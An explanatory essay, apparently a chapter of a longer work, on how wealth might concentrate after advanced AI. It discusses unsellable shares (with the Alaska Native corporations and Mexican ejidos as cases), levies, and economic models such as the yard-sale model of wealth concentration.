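Much of the case for correction depends on the claim that great wealth becomes power. In *Oligarchy* (2011), one of the fullest accounts of how this happens, the political scientist Jeffrey Winters defines oligarchs as people who control enough material wealth to defend their fortunes and social position with it. Some have kept private armies, and others have governed together or relied on a strongman. Where courts protect everyone's property, oligarchs can disarm and turn to what Winters calls income defence, paying lawyers, accountants and lobbyists to keep their taxes low.

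An enforcer that nobody can bribe or defeat makes private armies useless, and largely unnecessary, because it already guards every fortune. This is a serious objection to the claim that wealth always becomes power, since much of the historical evidence comes from places where the rich could buy soldiers and judges. But correcting the distribution would bring back the motive for income defence. A yearly levy would give billionaires a reason to look for ways to avoid it, including changes to the enforcer's rules that they would otherwise have little reason to seek.

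Even without force or bribery, an owner can gain power by owning what others depend on. A person who owns all the housing on a space station can set conditions on everyone who lives there, and the enforcer will evict tenants who break them. How much power this gives the owner depends more on the smallest holdings than on the largest. Meade's wealthy man can defy an employer because he has something to live on, and a tenant with savings and a way off the station can defy a landlord for the same reason. If everyone keeps enough to live well and can always leave, a landlord's billions give him much less power over tenants, except where he owns something with no good substitute, such as a home on Earth near a tenant's family.

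If people can amend the enforcer's rules by vote, the rich could also try to buy the votes. Suppose ten billion voters each receive $10,000 a year from a levy, and a group of owners wants to abolish it. Even if everyone else votes as if by coin toss, one vote has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the result. A voter who sells it therefore loses, on average, about ten cents of next year's payment and should accept a dollar. The owners could buy a majority for about $5 billion and save $100 trillion a year.

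A secret ballot and a ban on such contracts would prevent this. The owners could still promise everyone a dollar if the levy is abolished, but a voter would then have no reason to give up $10,000 to get it. Stopping the rich from paying for persuasion is much harder. Campaigns, research institutes and news services are legal ways to influence an election, and an enforcer that policed them would have to decide which political arguments people may pay to spread.

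Fixed rules would close this route. Winters's account therefore gives reason to worry mainly about enforcers whose rules are open to amendment.

### Unequal lifespans

The possibility of unequal lifespans is another argument for correction, and it does not depend on power. If owners can turn energy into extra years of life, the enforcer would be upholding a rule under which some people die much sooner than others because of how wealth was distributed when AI arrived.

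Every owner's share would be enormous. A galaxy of a hundred billion stars like the sun gives off about 10^55 joules over ten billion years. If its owner could capture and store all of that energy, it would power a mind that uses as little as a human brain, about 20 watts, for some 10^46 years. The owner of a thousand such galaxies could power the same mind for some 10^49 years.

Whether this gap is a grave injustice depends on how much the later years are worth. If each extra year is worth as much as the last, the person with one galaxy loses a great deal, but redistribution does not increase the total benefit, because moving a galaxy takes as many years from one person as it gives to another. The complaint then has to be about fairness. If later years are worth less, redistribution does increase the total, but someone who can already expect 10^46 years may be close to having everything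 a long life can offer. The argument is strongest for people who sold their galaxies and kept only enough for a few centuries, because they could lose something by dying early.

### Whether plenty makes inequality harmless

Defenders of free trade can reply that a rich minority without coercive power harms nobody if everyone has plenty. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the rich might all move to a planet of their own, so that most people never meet anyone richer than they are. Or each might rule a colony and compete for settlers by offering better conditions. Rivalry for status would mostly be over antiques and land on Earth.

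The reply fits the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view, as summarized by a teacher at Pomona College, that resources matter socially only through their effect on relationships between people. If the rich cannot command, exclude or humiliate anyone, Anderson's view gives no reason to take their galaxies. But competition among colonies protects settlers only if they can afford to leave, and children born in a colony did not choose its ruler. Even if no one gives orders, a society may also become divided by rank if most people come to see the largest owners as their superiors.

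Astral Codex Ten argues that governments would probably step in anyway, because voters who tolerate great fortunes while the economy needs investors may be less patient with immortal plutocrats who do no work. This would make early correction less urgent, but only if voters keep the power to tax, which the rich would have the most reason to take away.

The two sides could agree that everyone needs a secure minimum that covers a good life and a way out. They disagree about whether the enforcer should also limit the largest holdings. The case for limits is strong if wealthy people can use their wealth to influence the rules. Otherwise, it rests on fairness in lifespans and the claims of people born later, which a generous minimum might also meet. Nobody has observed a society with an incorruptible enforcer, so historical evidence cannot settle how much influence wealthy people would still have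 in one.

### Paying for what many people value

Wide ownership might also lead people to spend more on moral public goods, as Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) tentatively argues. These are things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries, but that none of them wants enough to pay for alone.

Suppose a million people own a galaxy each. Everyone values a galaxy of simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations, and cares nothing for simulations of anyone else. Without an agreement, they all simulate themselves. If they agree to build civilisations instead, each person gives up one galaxy of self-simulations and gets a million galaxies of civilisations, which makes everyone a thousand times better off by their own standards.

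Forethought also considers a case with $100 trillion to spend, in which people have some ordinary needs and value the shared good one five-billionth as much as they value simulations of themselves.

| Who decides | Ordinary needs | Simulations of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
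| Ten billion people, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

These gains could be lost if ownership became concentrated again, even if every sale were voluntary. If people value their private projects a million times as much as the shared good, ten million equal owners can each gain tenfold by cooperating, but a thousand owners would do better to ignore one another.

The argument supports dispersed ownership only when people can act together. Everyone would like the others to pay for a shared good, and Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can solve this problem, even with superintelligent help. A contract that requires everyone to sign fails if one person refuses, and if it requires only 90%, each person hopes to be among the 10% who don't have to sign. Forethought therefore prefers governments that tax people and spend the money on what they vote for. A levy that returned the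 money to individuals would keep ownership dispersed but would not fund the shared good.

The result also depends on what people want. If they spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on shared goods whatever the price, as many seem to do today, neither dispersal nor cooperation changes how much they spend. With other preferences, dispersal can reduce spending. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and each person keeps one unit before spending the rest on a shared good they care about only slightly. A single owner would give 99 units to the shared good, while ten equal owners would give 90 in total. People might also agree on something worthless or cruel, such as excessive punishment for wrongdoers, and the world would then be better if they had failed to cooperate.

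## The case for shares that cannot be sold

Taxes and transfers correct holdings after people have traded. Another approach is to give people what lawyers call inalienable shares, which they may use but never sell. This blocks one of the easiest routes to concentrated ownership from the start.

### Three ways to protect a share

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes three ways the law can protect what a person is entitled to. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the thing must buy it at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, others may take or damage it without the owner's consent if they pay compensation set by a public body. Under an inalienability rule, the owner may not sell it. *Limited Inalienability Rules* (Porat and Sugarman, 2019) illustrates the property rule with a watch that nobody may take without its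 owner's consent, and the liability rule with land that a neighbour may sometimes pollute if he pays for the harm.

The same thing, such as a house, can fall under all three rules. A buyer needs the owner's consent, the government can take the house for a road if it pays, and a sale is void if the owner was drunk. Likewise, an enforcer could forbid private sales of sunlight and still take a hundred slivers, at a fair price, for a solar collector that needs them all. So a ban on selling need not make it easier for one stubborn owner to block a project.

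### Reasons to forbid a willing seller

Some sales harm people who have no part in them. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a landowner sells to a polluter and all the neighbours suffer. They could pay him not to sell, but each would rather let the others pay. The state could charge the buyer for the harm, or forbid the sale if the harm is clearly too large or impossible to price. A sale to someone who already owns a billion galaxies is similar, because it slightly increases a power that affects everyone else.

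But that harm depends on how much the buyer already owns. If a person with one galaxy buys a second, others have little to fear. The argument from harm to others is therefore a better case for limiting large buyers, or for a charge that rises with the buyer's holding, than for banning all sales.

A ban can also protect sellers from themselves. Calabresi and Melamed call it "self paternalism" when people bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. They call it true paternalism when others decide that they know better than the seller. A ban on selling galaxies would be self paternalism for people who voted for it and true paternalism for people who voted against it. The enforcer could avoid true paternalism by letting each person choose whether to lock their own share, but those most likely to sell rashly might also be the least likely to choose the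 lock.

The legal philosopher Margaret Jane Radin gives a different reason in *Market-Inalienability* (1987), where she argues that people should not treat things closely bound up with a person as goods with a price. In an earlier article, she compares two stolen wedding rings. Insurance money fully compensates a jeweller, but it may not compensate a loving wearer at all, because the ring has become part of the wearer's life. Radin rejects the charge that this view is paternalistic, because she thinks freedom includes the conditions a person needs to develop, not only the ability to trade whatever one likes.

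A galaxy that its owner has never seen is more like the jeweller's ring. But if a person's mind runs on energy from their share, the part of the share that keeps them alive is closer to a body than to an investment, and Radin's argument applies to it. She also warns that where power is unequal, a ban on sales can hurt the people it is supposed to protect, such as when a poor person has nothing else to sell. This would matter less if everyone already had enough to live well.

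Law and economics scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman added in the 1980s that a ban on sales can help a benefit reach the people it is meant for. The United States gave homesteads to settlers who would live on the land and farm it, which made the offer less attractive to speculators. She also pointed to votes, which would no longer serve their purpose in a democracy if people could sell them.

### Locking the shares, or holding most of them back

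In July 2026, a critic of the scheme in *AI 2040* proposed banning people from selling the space resources that determine how long they live, pledging them as collateral or leasing them for a thousand years. The critic points out that the law already stops people from selling their organs, their Social Security benefits or themselves, and that when Russians could sell their privatisation vouchers, most sold them cheaply.

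The comparison with slavery is weaker than it looks, because a person who sells himself loses the power to make any further choices, while a person who sells one of two galaxies can still expect to live for some 10^46 years on the other. Even a trillionth of a galaxy would power a mind like ours for 10^34 years. If the aim is to stop people from selling so much that they die early, the enforcer needs to ban the sale of only a tiny part of each share. Banning the sale of the whole share makes sense if the aim is to keep lifespans equal, but that is a different reason from protecting the seller.

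The critic also suggests leaving most resources unallocated. People would receive everything within 1,000 light-years now, and later competitions or civic processes would assign the rest one shell at a time, each 1,000 light-years thick. People could then correct one round's mistakes in the next. Almost everything would remain for later rounds, because outer shells are larger. If matter were spread evenly, the second shell would hold seven times as much as the first region, and the tenth 271 times as much.

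Waiting a thousand years would put only about one galaxy in five million out of reach, because the edge of the region that spacecraft could ever reach is about 16 billion light-years away and moves closer by roughly one light-year each year. A competition is a riskier way to assign the shells, since people could use what they won in one round to win the next. The critic accepts that later rounds would need an adjustment for this. Equal instalments avoid the problem, except for the question of how to count copies of people.

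Staged release also needs its own ban on selling instalments before they are paid out. Suppose a person is due $50,000 in a hundred years and discounts future money at 5% a year. That instalment is worth about $380 to them today. If people could sell such instalments now, a patient buyer could quickly collect many of them for about that price each.

### Capital instead of cash

The same choice comes up in proposals for sharing the wealth of a fully automated economy. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) arranges these proposals by how much control they give people over the capital that produces the income.

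| Scheme | What people receive | Who controls the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | The owners |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments | The owners, under laws made by elected governments |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from a public fund | The state, as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Their own stock and its dividends | Citizens, as shareholders |
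| Basic capital with kill switches | Equipment they can direct, shut down or destroy | Each citizen directly |

Kill switches would let people shut down machines, much as striking workers withhold their labour. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous, but they use it to show what direct control would mean.

People who receive cash can buy capital with it, so a government needs a reason to hand out capital instead. Trammell and Ho give three. People may save too little or invest badly. Concentrated control of capital may harm everyone else, for example if the richest owners can mobilise drones that build more drones. And a government may be able to manage capital, or fit it with kill switches, more cheaply than millions of small owners could.

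The first two reasons also support restrictions on selling, because capital that people can sell immediately is little different from cash. The third points towards a common fund. If the enforcer guarantees everyone's income, the main reason to give people capital is to limit the harm from concentrated control.

A ban on selling may not prevent that harm. Suppose ten billion people keep their shares forever but all lease them to the same company. Ownership would remain equal, but one company would decide how all the resources are used.

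### Alaska Native stock

The longest-running large experiment with unsellable shares is in Alaska. In 1971, Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives by giving about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion to new corporations. GAO's *Regional Alaska Native Corporations* (2012), a review by Congress's auditors, counts about 78,700 original shareholders in the regional corporations, each with up to 100 shares. The law banned the sale of these shares for 20 years.

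The ban covers more than sales. According to *Issuing New Stock in Ancsa Corporations*, holders may not pledge their stock or sign it over in advance, and creditors cannot seize it, even in bankruptcy. Native leaders pushed to keep these protections as 1991 approached, and Congress extended them with *Public Law 100-241* (1988). Opponents complained that this took away rights that other shareholders have.

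Under the U.S. Code, the restrictions now generally last until a corporation's shareholders vote to end them. The board can usually propose this once every five years, and shareholders can force a vote by petition once every two years. If the vote fails, the corporation may grant shareholders who voted to end the restrictions the right to demand payment for their shares, so that they can leave without an outsider buying in. The corporations have kept their stock off the market, which suggests that many shareholders see the restrictions as a way to bind themselves.

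Even if shareholders cannot sell their stock, a corporation may still lose what it owns, including its land, to creditors. *ANCSA at 35* (2007) explains that Congress therefore also shielded undeveloped land from taxes and debts.

Equal numbers of shares did not make people equally rich either. The regional corporation Doyon was entitled to about 1,350 acres per original shareholder, while Sealaska was entitled to about 37. To narrow such gaps, the law makes each of the 12 land-owning regional corporations put 70% of its timber and mineral revenue into a common pool. They divide the pool in proportion to the number of Natives originally enrolled in each region. Another corporation, for Natives living outside Alaska, received no land and no part of the pool. GAO reports that it had been insolvent since 2007. Its shareholders could not have sold their stock and invested the money somewhere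 safer.

People born after 1971 had no shares unless they inherited them. By 2012, shareholders of five of the 13 regional corporations had voted to issue new stock to younger people, although this could reduce their own dividends. Inheritance can also make holdings unequal even if nobody sells, since someone who inherits from three childless aunts can end up with 400 shares.

The ban has clearly kept outsiders from buying up the stock. Its cost is harder to judge, because stock that nobody can sell has no market price.

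### Mexico's ejidos

Better evidence on the drawbacks comes from Mexico, where the government broke up large estates between 1914 and 1992 and gave the land to farming communities called ejidos. Members received plots to farm but could not sell them, rent them out or hire labourers to work them. If a plot lay uncultivated for two years, a state commission could give it to someone else.

A constitutional reform in 1992 ended this system. From 1993 to 2006, the government gave certificates of ownership to about 3.6 million families. The certificates covered about half of Mexico's farmland, according to Gonzalez-Navarro's *Certified migrate*. Families could now leave their plots without losing them, and could rent them out or sell them to other members. Selling to outsiders still required a further procedure.

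*Delinking Land Rights from Land Use* (de Janvry, Emerick and colleagues, 2015) compares changes in communities that received their certificates early with changes in those that received them late. Certification made a household 28% more likely to have a member who had moved away, an increase of 1.5 percentage points, and reduced the communities' population by about 4%. The cultivated area did not shrink, because the people who stayed took over the land, and the average farm grew by about 5–10%. The old rules had apparently kept people farming who could have done better elsewhere.

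The effect on living standards is less certain. The study found no clear change in total consumption, though non-food spending rose by about 17% in communities that had held certificates for more than six months. Total consumption rose by about 7.5% in areas with poor land, but the estimated change was slightly negative in areas with better land.

A simple ban on selling galaxies would do less harm than these figures suggest. De Janvry and colleagues attribute the migration mainly to the end of the rule that people had to farm their land or lose it. An owner who could lease out a galaxy while living on Earth would be free to move. The figures also don't show how concentrated ownership became, because average farm size includes rented land and can rise only modestly even if one family buys a lot of land.

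The ejido also shows how restrictions can give power to the people who enforce them. Some political scientists argue that the ruling party kept farmers' rights incomplete so that the farmers would depend on it. People in parts of the country traded plots illegally anyway.

### What owners lose when they can only lease

Suppose Nina's share brings in $2,500 a year and she values money 5% less for each year she has to wait. The whole share is worth $50,000 to her. It is worth $250,000 to a more patient buyer, who values money only 1% less for each year of waiting. If the enforcer bans sales but allows leases paid in advance, Nina and the buyer would value a lease as follows.

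| Length of lease | Worth to Nina | Worth to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $19,300 | $23,700 |
| 50 years | $45,600 | $98,000 |
| 100 years | $49,600 | $157,600 |
| Forever | $50,000 | $250,000 |

With a 50-year limit on leases, Nina can still raise most of what she thinks the whole share is worth, and possibly more, and she gets the share back when the lease ends. This makes the complaint about paternalism much weaker, at least for owners who simply want money soon.

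The limit blocks a valuable trade. Income after the fiftieth year is worth about $4,400 today to Nina and $152,000 to the buyer, so both would gain if she could sell it. But such sales would also move shares permanently from impatient people to patient ones, which the ban is meant to prevent. A levy could instead allow the sale and tax the buyer afterwards.

Leasing also works better for resources that use doesn't deplete. A tenant can return a field but not hydrogen that has been burned, so a lease that lets the tenant use up a galaxy's fuel is a sale, whatever its length. Sunlight is easier to lease because the sun gives it off whether or not anyone collects it.

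*Splitting the Sun Equally* (2026) sketches a rental market of this kind. Each of nine billion people would own an equal share of the sun's output, and each share would be over 2,000 times the power all of humanity uses now. Anyone whose solar panels collected more than their own share would have to rent the extra from other owners, starting with the cheapest offers. Panels that large would be hard to hide, so the rule would be fairly easy to enforce.

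### How to rebuild a forbidden sale

When the law bans a sale, an owner and a buyer who both want it can often get the same result through other contracts. For example, the law might forbid Nina to sell or pledge her share but let her borrow money, sign one-year leases and appoint an agent.

A buyer lends Nina $50,000 at 5% interest, with no repayment date, so she owes him $2,500 a year. She leases him her share for the same amount, so the rent cancels the interest. The lease renews automatically, and she appoints him as her agent, with power to vote and make decisions for her. If she ends the arrangement, she must repay the $50,000 at once, and he can take her house if she does not. Nina is still the registered owner, but she has received the price of the share, the buyer has its income and control over it, and she cannot easily get out once she has spent the money.

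The enforcer could ban each of these contracts, but people also use loans, leases and agents for ordinary purposes. American law instead lets holders sell some Alaska Native stock but denies it a vote if its owner is neither a Native nor a descendant of one. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who can direct how the stock votes, or decide when to sell it, counts as an owner. So does anyone who sets up a trust, proxy or pooling arrangement to evade the rule.

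A superintelligent enforcer could apply such a test to Nina's contracts as a whole, but it would have to read everyone's contracts, which brings back Hume's worry about inquisition. A less intrusive method is to wait for a dispute and refuse to enforce any deal that amounts to a sale. Few people would then lend Nina $50,000, because she could keep both the money and the share.

Refusing to enforce contracts would not stop pressure that doesn't rely on the courts. *Splitting the Sun Equally* gives the example of solar companies that hire only people who rent them their sunlight cheaply. It suggests matching owners with tenants anonymously, so that no employer can tell whose slice it is renting. But then owners could not choose their tenants. A pacifist's sunlight might power a weapons factory, and two people with different values could no longer agree to use their slices for something they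 both cared about.

Even a ban that nobody could evade would cover only the original shares. A company could rent sunlight from millions of people, pay them all a fair price, and invest its profits in machines until it owned most of the machines in the solar system. Every owner would still have their share and the rent from it, but the enforcer would need another rule to limit the company.

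## Whether fair trades concentrate wealth by chance

A ban on selling shares would still let people trade and invest what their shares earn, and some would be luckier than others. How much luck alone can concentrate holdings matters to the argument over Nozick, because neither Mack nor Barnes had evidence about the combined effect of many innocent trades. Physicists and economists have studied this question with models in which everyone is equally skilled, patient and honest. In the simplest models, people start with equal holdings and a few end up with nearly everything. How long that takes depends on how much people risk at a time, and a small levy or pooling risks can prevent it.

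### The yard-sale model

In the yard-sale model, two people meet at random and stake a fraction b of the poorer one's wealth on a fair coin toss. The winner takes the stake, and both move on to other partners. The physicist Anirban Chakraborti proposed the model in 2002, and the science writer Brian Hayes named it soon afterwards. The coin toss represents mistakes about value. If two people swap things of equal value, neither gets richer, but a shopper who pays $60 for a lamp worth $50 loses $10 to the seller. *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues, 2015) treats such mistakes as random instead of trying to explain each one.

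Suppose Mia and Leo have $100 each and stake 20% on a coin toss. Mia wins, so she has $120 and Leo has $80. The next stake is 20% of Leo's wealth, or $16. If Leo wins that toss, he has $96 and Mia has $104, even though each has won once.

Nobody loses on average. A poorer party with wealth w ends up with either (1 + b)w or (1 − b)w, and the average of the two is w. But gains and losses multiply over many trades, so a typical person's fortunes depend on the average change in the logarithm of wealth:

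½ ln(1 + b) + ½ ln(1 − b) = ½ ln(1 − b²).

At b = 0.2 this is about −0.02, so the poorer party's typical wealth shrinks by about 2% per trade. Someone who trades 100 times with richer people and wins exactly half the time has 13% of their original wealth left. Someone who wins 60 times has seven and a half times their original wealth, and a few such winners keep the average unchanged. The richer party risks a smaller share of their wealth. If they are ten times as rich as their partner, the same stake is 2% of their wealth, and their typical percentage loss is a hundredth as large.

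The Gini coefficient depends on the gaps in wealth between people. If a stake is too small to change anyone's rank, a win for the richer party widens those gaps by exactly as much as a win for the poorer party narrows them. If the stake is large enough for one person to overtake another, the gap between those two closes and then reopens with their order reversed, so the gaps grow on average over both outcomes.

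*An H theorem for Boltzmann's equation for the Yard-Sale Model* (Boghosian, Johnson and Marcq, 2014) proved that in a very large population the Gini coefficient never falls and approaches 1. *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model* (2023) shows that in a population of any fixed size, one person ends up with everything with probability 1. Starting from equal shares delays this outcome but does not prevent it.

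### Adding a levy and an advantage for the rich

Boghosian and colleagues then add a levy that takes the same small percentage of everyone's wealth and pays the proceeds out equally. As long as the coin stays fair, inequality settles at a level that depends on the levy per trade divided by b². By their formula, if people stake 20%, a levy of 0.04% per trade leaves a Gini coefficient of about 0.87. A levy of 0.9% lowers it to 0.5, and one of about 6% lowers it to 0.25. A small levy is therefore enough to stop one person from owning everything, though Hume was right that near-perfect equality would be very costly to maintain.

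But the coin may not be fair. Rich people often earn better returns and borrow more cheaply, so Boghosian and colleagues tilt the coin towards the richer party in proportion to the gap in wealth. The strength of this tilt is ζ (zeta), and the rate of the levy is τ (tau). If ζ is smaller than τ, no single owner holds a noticeable fraction of a very large economy. If ζ is larger, one owner ends up with a fraction 1 − τ/ζ of all wealth. That owner holds a fifth of all wealth when ζ is 25% larger than τ, and half when ζ is twice τ.

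Under this rule, the top owner's share grows gradually from zero as the advantage passes the threshold. In an earlier model by other physicists, the richer party had the same advantage however small the wealth gap, and wealth shifted suddenly to a single owner. An enforcer would therefore need to know how the advantage works as well as how large it is. If richer people all had slightly better AI negotiators, for instance, wealth might shift to one owner with little warning.

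### How well the model fits American wealth

In *The Affine Wealth Model*, Li, Boghosian and Li (2016) compared a version of this model with the US Survey of Consumer Finances, which records every three years what American families own and owe. They added the 400 richest Americans, whom the survey leaves out, and let people in the model fall into debt. They then adjusted three numbers (the levy, the advantage of the rich and the depth of debt) to match the share of wealth held by the poorest 10%, 20% and so on. For the ten surveys from 1989 to 2016, the average error was less than 0.16%. In the best fit for each survey, the United States was above the threshold, and an oligarchy held between 22% and 32% of all wealth.

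The model fits the data very well, but the oligarchy's share of wealth is much less certain. For 2013, the oligarchy holds about 30% of American wealth in the model with debt and about 8% in a version without debt. No single American or handful of Americans owns close to 30% of the country's wealth, so the figure is better read as a measure of how steeply wealth rises near the top.

A close fit also does not show that the model correctly explains why wealth concentrates. Li and colleagues assume that wealth had already settled into its long-run pattern in each survey year, although the Gini coefficient rose from 0.79 to 0.86 over the period. Other explanations remain possible, and Vilks (2025) notes that economists do not agree on why wealth has become more concentrated.

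One comparison does favour the yard-sale model. Li and colleagues also tried a model in which people gamble separately with their own wealth and pay a levy. When each model had one adjustable number, this one fitted the 2013 data noticeably worse than the yard-sale model with a levy.

Boghosian and colleagues suggest that the threshold may also separate industrial societies from hunter-gatherer societies, most of which have wealth Gini coefficients of 0.25 or less. But hunter-gatherers own little that they can stake, save or invest, which could explain the difference without any threshold.

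### Luck in investment

Wealth can also become unequal when people don't trade with each other. Suppose everyone starts with the same wealth and invests it in their own venture. The ventures have the same expected return, but their actual returns vary independently with a yearly standard deviation, or volatility, of s. After T years, the logarithms of people's wealth form a bell curve with a standard deviation of s√T.

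The richest 1% of people are those at least 2.33 standard deviations above the middle of this curve. To find how much they own, count dollars instead of people. The dollars form a bell curve of the same width, but its middle is s√T standard deviations higher, because rich people hold more of them. The richest 1% therefore own a share of

Φ(s√T − 2.33),

where Φ(x) is the fraction of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its middle.

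| Yearly volatility | Share of richest 1% after 100 years | After 400 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 9% | 23% |
| 10% | 9% | 37% | 80% |
| 20% | 37% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

The mathematics is close to that of the yard sale. Typical wealth grows more slowly than average wealth by s²/2 a year, where s is the volatility. At a volatility of 20%, the difference is 2% a year. The poorer party in a yard-sale trade also typically loses 2% in one trade when b = 0.2.

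Fernholz and Fernholz (2014), in *Instability and Concentration in the Distribution of Wealth*, reached the same result with households that choose sensibly how much to save and invest. The households live forever and are equally patient, able and well paid. Each can put money into a safe asset or a risky venture of its own, but cannot share its risks with the others. Fernholz and Fernholz proved that the richest household's share of wealth, averaged over time, approaches 100%.

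However, the richest household changes over time. In one simulation of a million households, a single household owned practically everything after a little over 1,000 years, but about 500 years later the richest household owned less than 20%. This turnover would be somewhat reassuring if nobody could change the rules being enforced. But if the rules can be amended, a household that owns everything for a few centuries has plenty of time to make its position permanent by changing them.

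How fast wealth concentrates depends on how much risk people choose to take. In the main example, the risky venture returns 7% a year on average with a volatility of 20%, and the safe asset returns 3%. A moderately cautious household puts half its total wealth (including the value of its future wages) into the venture, so its wealth has a volatility of 10%. After 500 years, the richest 1% then own about half of all wealth.

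Safer ventures can make wealth concentrate faster. If the venture's volatility falls to 10%, the same household borrows and invests four times as much, and the volatility of its wealth doubles to 20%. In the simulation with 20% wealth volatility, the richest 1% own over a third of all wealth within a century and nearly all of it within 600 years. A limit on borrowing could therefore slow concentration even without making the ventures safer.

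### How large a levy luck would require

*Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy* (Bouchaud and Mézard, 2000) shows that if random returns continue but some wealth flows back to everyone, inequality settles into a stable pattern with a Pareto tail. This means that among the rich, the fraction of people with more than x times the average wealth falls in proportion to 1/x^μ, so a larger μ means fewer huge fortunes. If μ is 2, for example, fortunes ten times as large are a hundred times as rare.

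With a yearly levy that the enforcer pays out equally, and no other flow of wealth between people, their result gives

μ = 1 + 2 × levy / s².

The full distribution also gives the share of wealth held by the richest 1%. At a volatility of 20%, this share settles at the following levels.

| Yearly levy | Exponent μ | Share of richest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | None (no stable pattern) | Approaches 100% |
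| 0.5% | 1.25 | 45% |
| 1% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 2% | 2 | 14% |
| 4% | 3 | 7% |

A levy of 2% a year would thus keep the richest 1%'s share of wealth well below its level in the United States today, as long as no one earns persistently better returns than anyone else. The levy reduces inequality only because the proceeds are paid out equally. Taking the same percentage from everyone leaves each person's share of the total unchanged, so if the enforcer destroyed what it collected, wealth would be no more equal. The payout also has to add to people's wealth. If those with little spend it all, they will live better but own no more than before.

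### Why anyone would accept such bets

*Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* (2023) explains that neither party in the yard-sale model has a strategic reason to refuse a trade, because the expected gain from each trade is zero. Hayes contrasted this with a model in which the loser gives up a fraction of their own wealth. In that model, the richer party loses on average and would trade with a poorer person only if tricked or robbed, so Hayes called it the theft-and-fraud model.

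Risking 20% of one's wealth for an expected gain of zero is unwise. *Multiplicative Asset Exchange with Arbitrary Return Distributions* (2011) compares the poorer party to a gambler who stakes a fixed fraction of their wealth on every bet. A gambler who wants the fastest long-run growth should follow the Kelly rule, which at even stakes means betting a fraction 2p − 1 when the chance of winning is p, and therefore nothing on a fair coin. If the poorer party always has an edge and stakes the Kelly amount, wealth settles into an exponential distribution, in which the richest 1% own less than 6% of the total, rather than piling up with one person.

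The better defence of the model is that people do not see themselves as betting. They buy a lamp because they want one, and they gain from the purchase even if they overpay a little. But such mistakes are usually small. The typical loss depends on b², so a mistake worth 0.1% of the poorer party's wealth concentrates wealth only 1/40,000 as much as one worth 20%. It would take four million of these small trades to match 100 large ones, or about 1,100 years at ten trades a day. AI advisers that check prices for both sides could slow the process further.

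Everyday shopping is therefore unlikely to create an oligarchy by chance. Rare, large decisions matter far more, such as selling a galaxy, buying a house or putting one's savings into a single company.

Some people would also gamble knowingly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect more people to value each extra unit of resources as much as the last, and such people would not mind staking everything on a fair coin toss. If a million of them played double or nothing against each other for ten rounds, about 1,000 would own everything. Dworkin would see little wrong with the losses, since the gamblers chose the risk, but the winners would still have a great deal of power. An enforcer could cap the fraction of a holding that anyone may stake at once. *Limiting risk to reduce inequality* (2025) studies limits of this kind in the yard-sale model.

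Trade can also make people more equal. In Bouchaud and Mézard's model, people spend in proportion to their wealth, and what one person spends is another's income. The rich therefore pay out more than they receive, and if everyone trades with everyone else, spending 1% of one's wealth each year has the same equalising effect as a 1% levy. Bouchaud and Mézard conclude that encouraging exchange reduces inequality, whereas in the yard-sale model every additional trade adds to it. When a rich person buys a lamp from someone poorer, Bouchaud and Mézard's model describes the payment, and the yard-sale model describes the mistake in the price, which could favour either person. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the rich spend and how large the mistakes are, so the yard-sale theorem does not establish that trade by itself leads to oligarchy.

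### What production and wages change

In the yard-sale model, people only pass around a fixed amount of wealth. In 2006, the economists Mauro Gallegati, Steve Keen, Thomas Lux and Paul Ormerod criticised physicists for relying on such models. *Why Money Trickles Up* (2011) quotes their argument that a model without production cannot realistically describe how industrial economies generate income. In *Response to "Worrying Trends in Econophysics"*, the physicist McCauley disputed parts of their critique but wrote that much of it repeated criticisms he had long made. Boghosian and colleagues likewise say their model needs production and consumption before anyone uses it to design policy.

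*Kinetic models of immediate exchange* (2015) defends leaving production and consumption out of the exchange model on the grounds that they drop out of the equations if they affect everyone uniformly. This is true if everyone's wealth grows by the same percentage, because each person's share of the total then stays the same. But the argument does not cover wages, which help small fortunes catch up, as Meade's formula shows.

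Suppose everyone saves the same amount from their wages each year, equal to 2% of average wealth. In the model of random returns, this has exactly the same effect on relative wealth as a 2% levy on wealth paid out equally. If average wealth is five times the yearly wage, people need to save only a tenth of their wages.

Ordinary wages may therefore be one reason why wealth has not already ended up with a few families by chance. But wages limit this concentration only as long as they keep pace with wealth. Fernholz and Fernholz found something similar when they modelled households with limited lifespans. Wages could stabilise the distribution unless parents were so keen to leave bequests that inherited fortunes outgrew what anyone could earn. Full automation would remove this limit on the effects of luck too. An equal division would help at first, but as fortunes diverged, people who had lost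 most of their holdings would have no wages to rebuild them.

Economic growth does not limit the concentration of wealth as wages do. Kohlrausch and Gonçalves (2026), in *Does a rising tide lift all boats?*, simulated 1,000 people who make yard-sale trades with their contacts while their wealth also grows at random rates. To protect the poor, the model favours the poorer party in each trade, raising its chance of winning by up to ten percentage points in one version. In that version, the richest 1% held about 20% of all wealth when there were no random differences in growth, and over 95% when the differences were large.

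In the simulation, faster average growth reduced inequality, but it helped the poorest only where protection was strong. Part of the reduction occurs because average growth of 50% per step makes the same random shocks smaller relative to everyone's wealth. Real economies grow far less than that between one shock and the next.

Production could also make up for losses. *Endogenous wealth cycles from common destruction, production, and delayed relationship repair* (2026) describes a model in which wealth is sometimes destroyed instead of changing hands, and distinguishes rebuilding through new production from returning taxes. Under its rule for losses, if three people have wealth of 1, 2 and 3, the poorest person's expected loss as a share of their wealth is more than twice the richest person's, so conflicts that nobody wins can still increase inequality.

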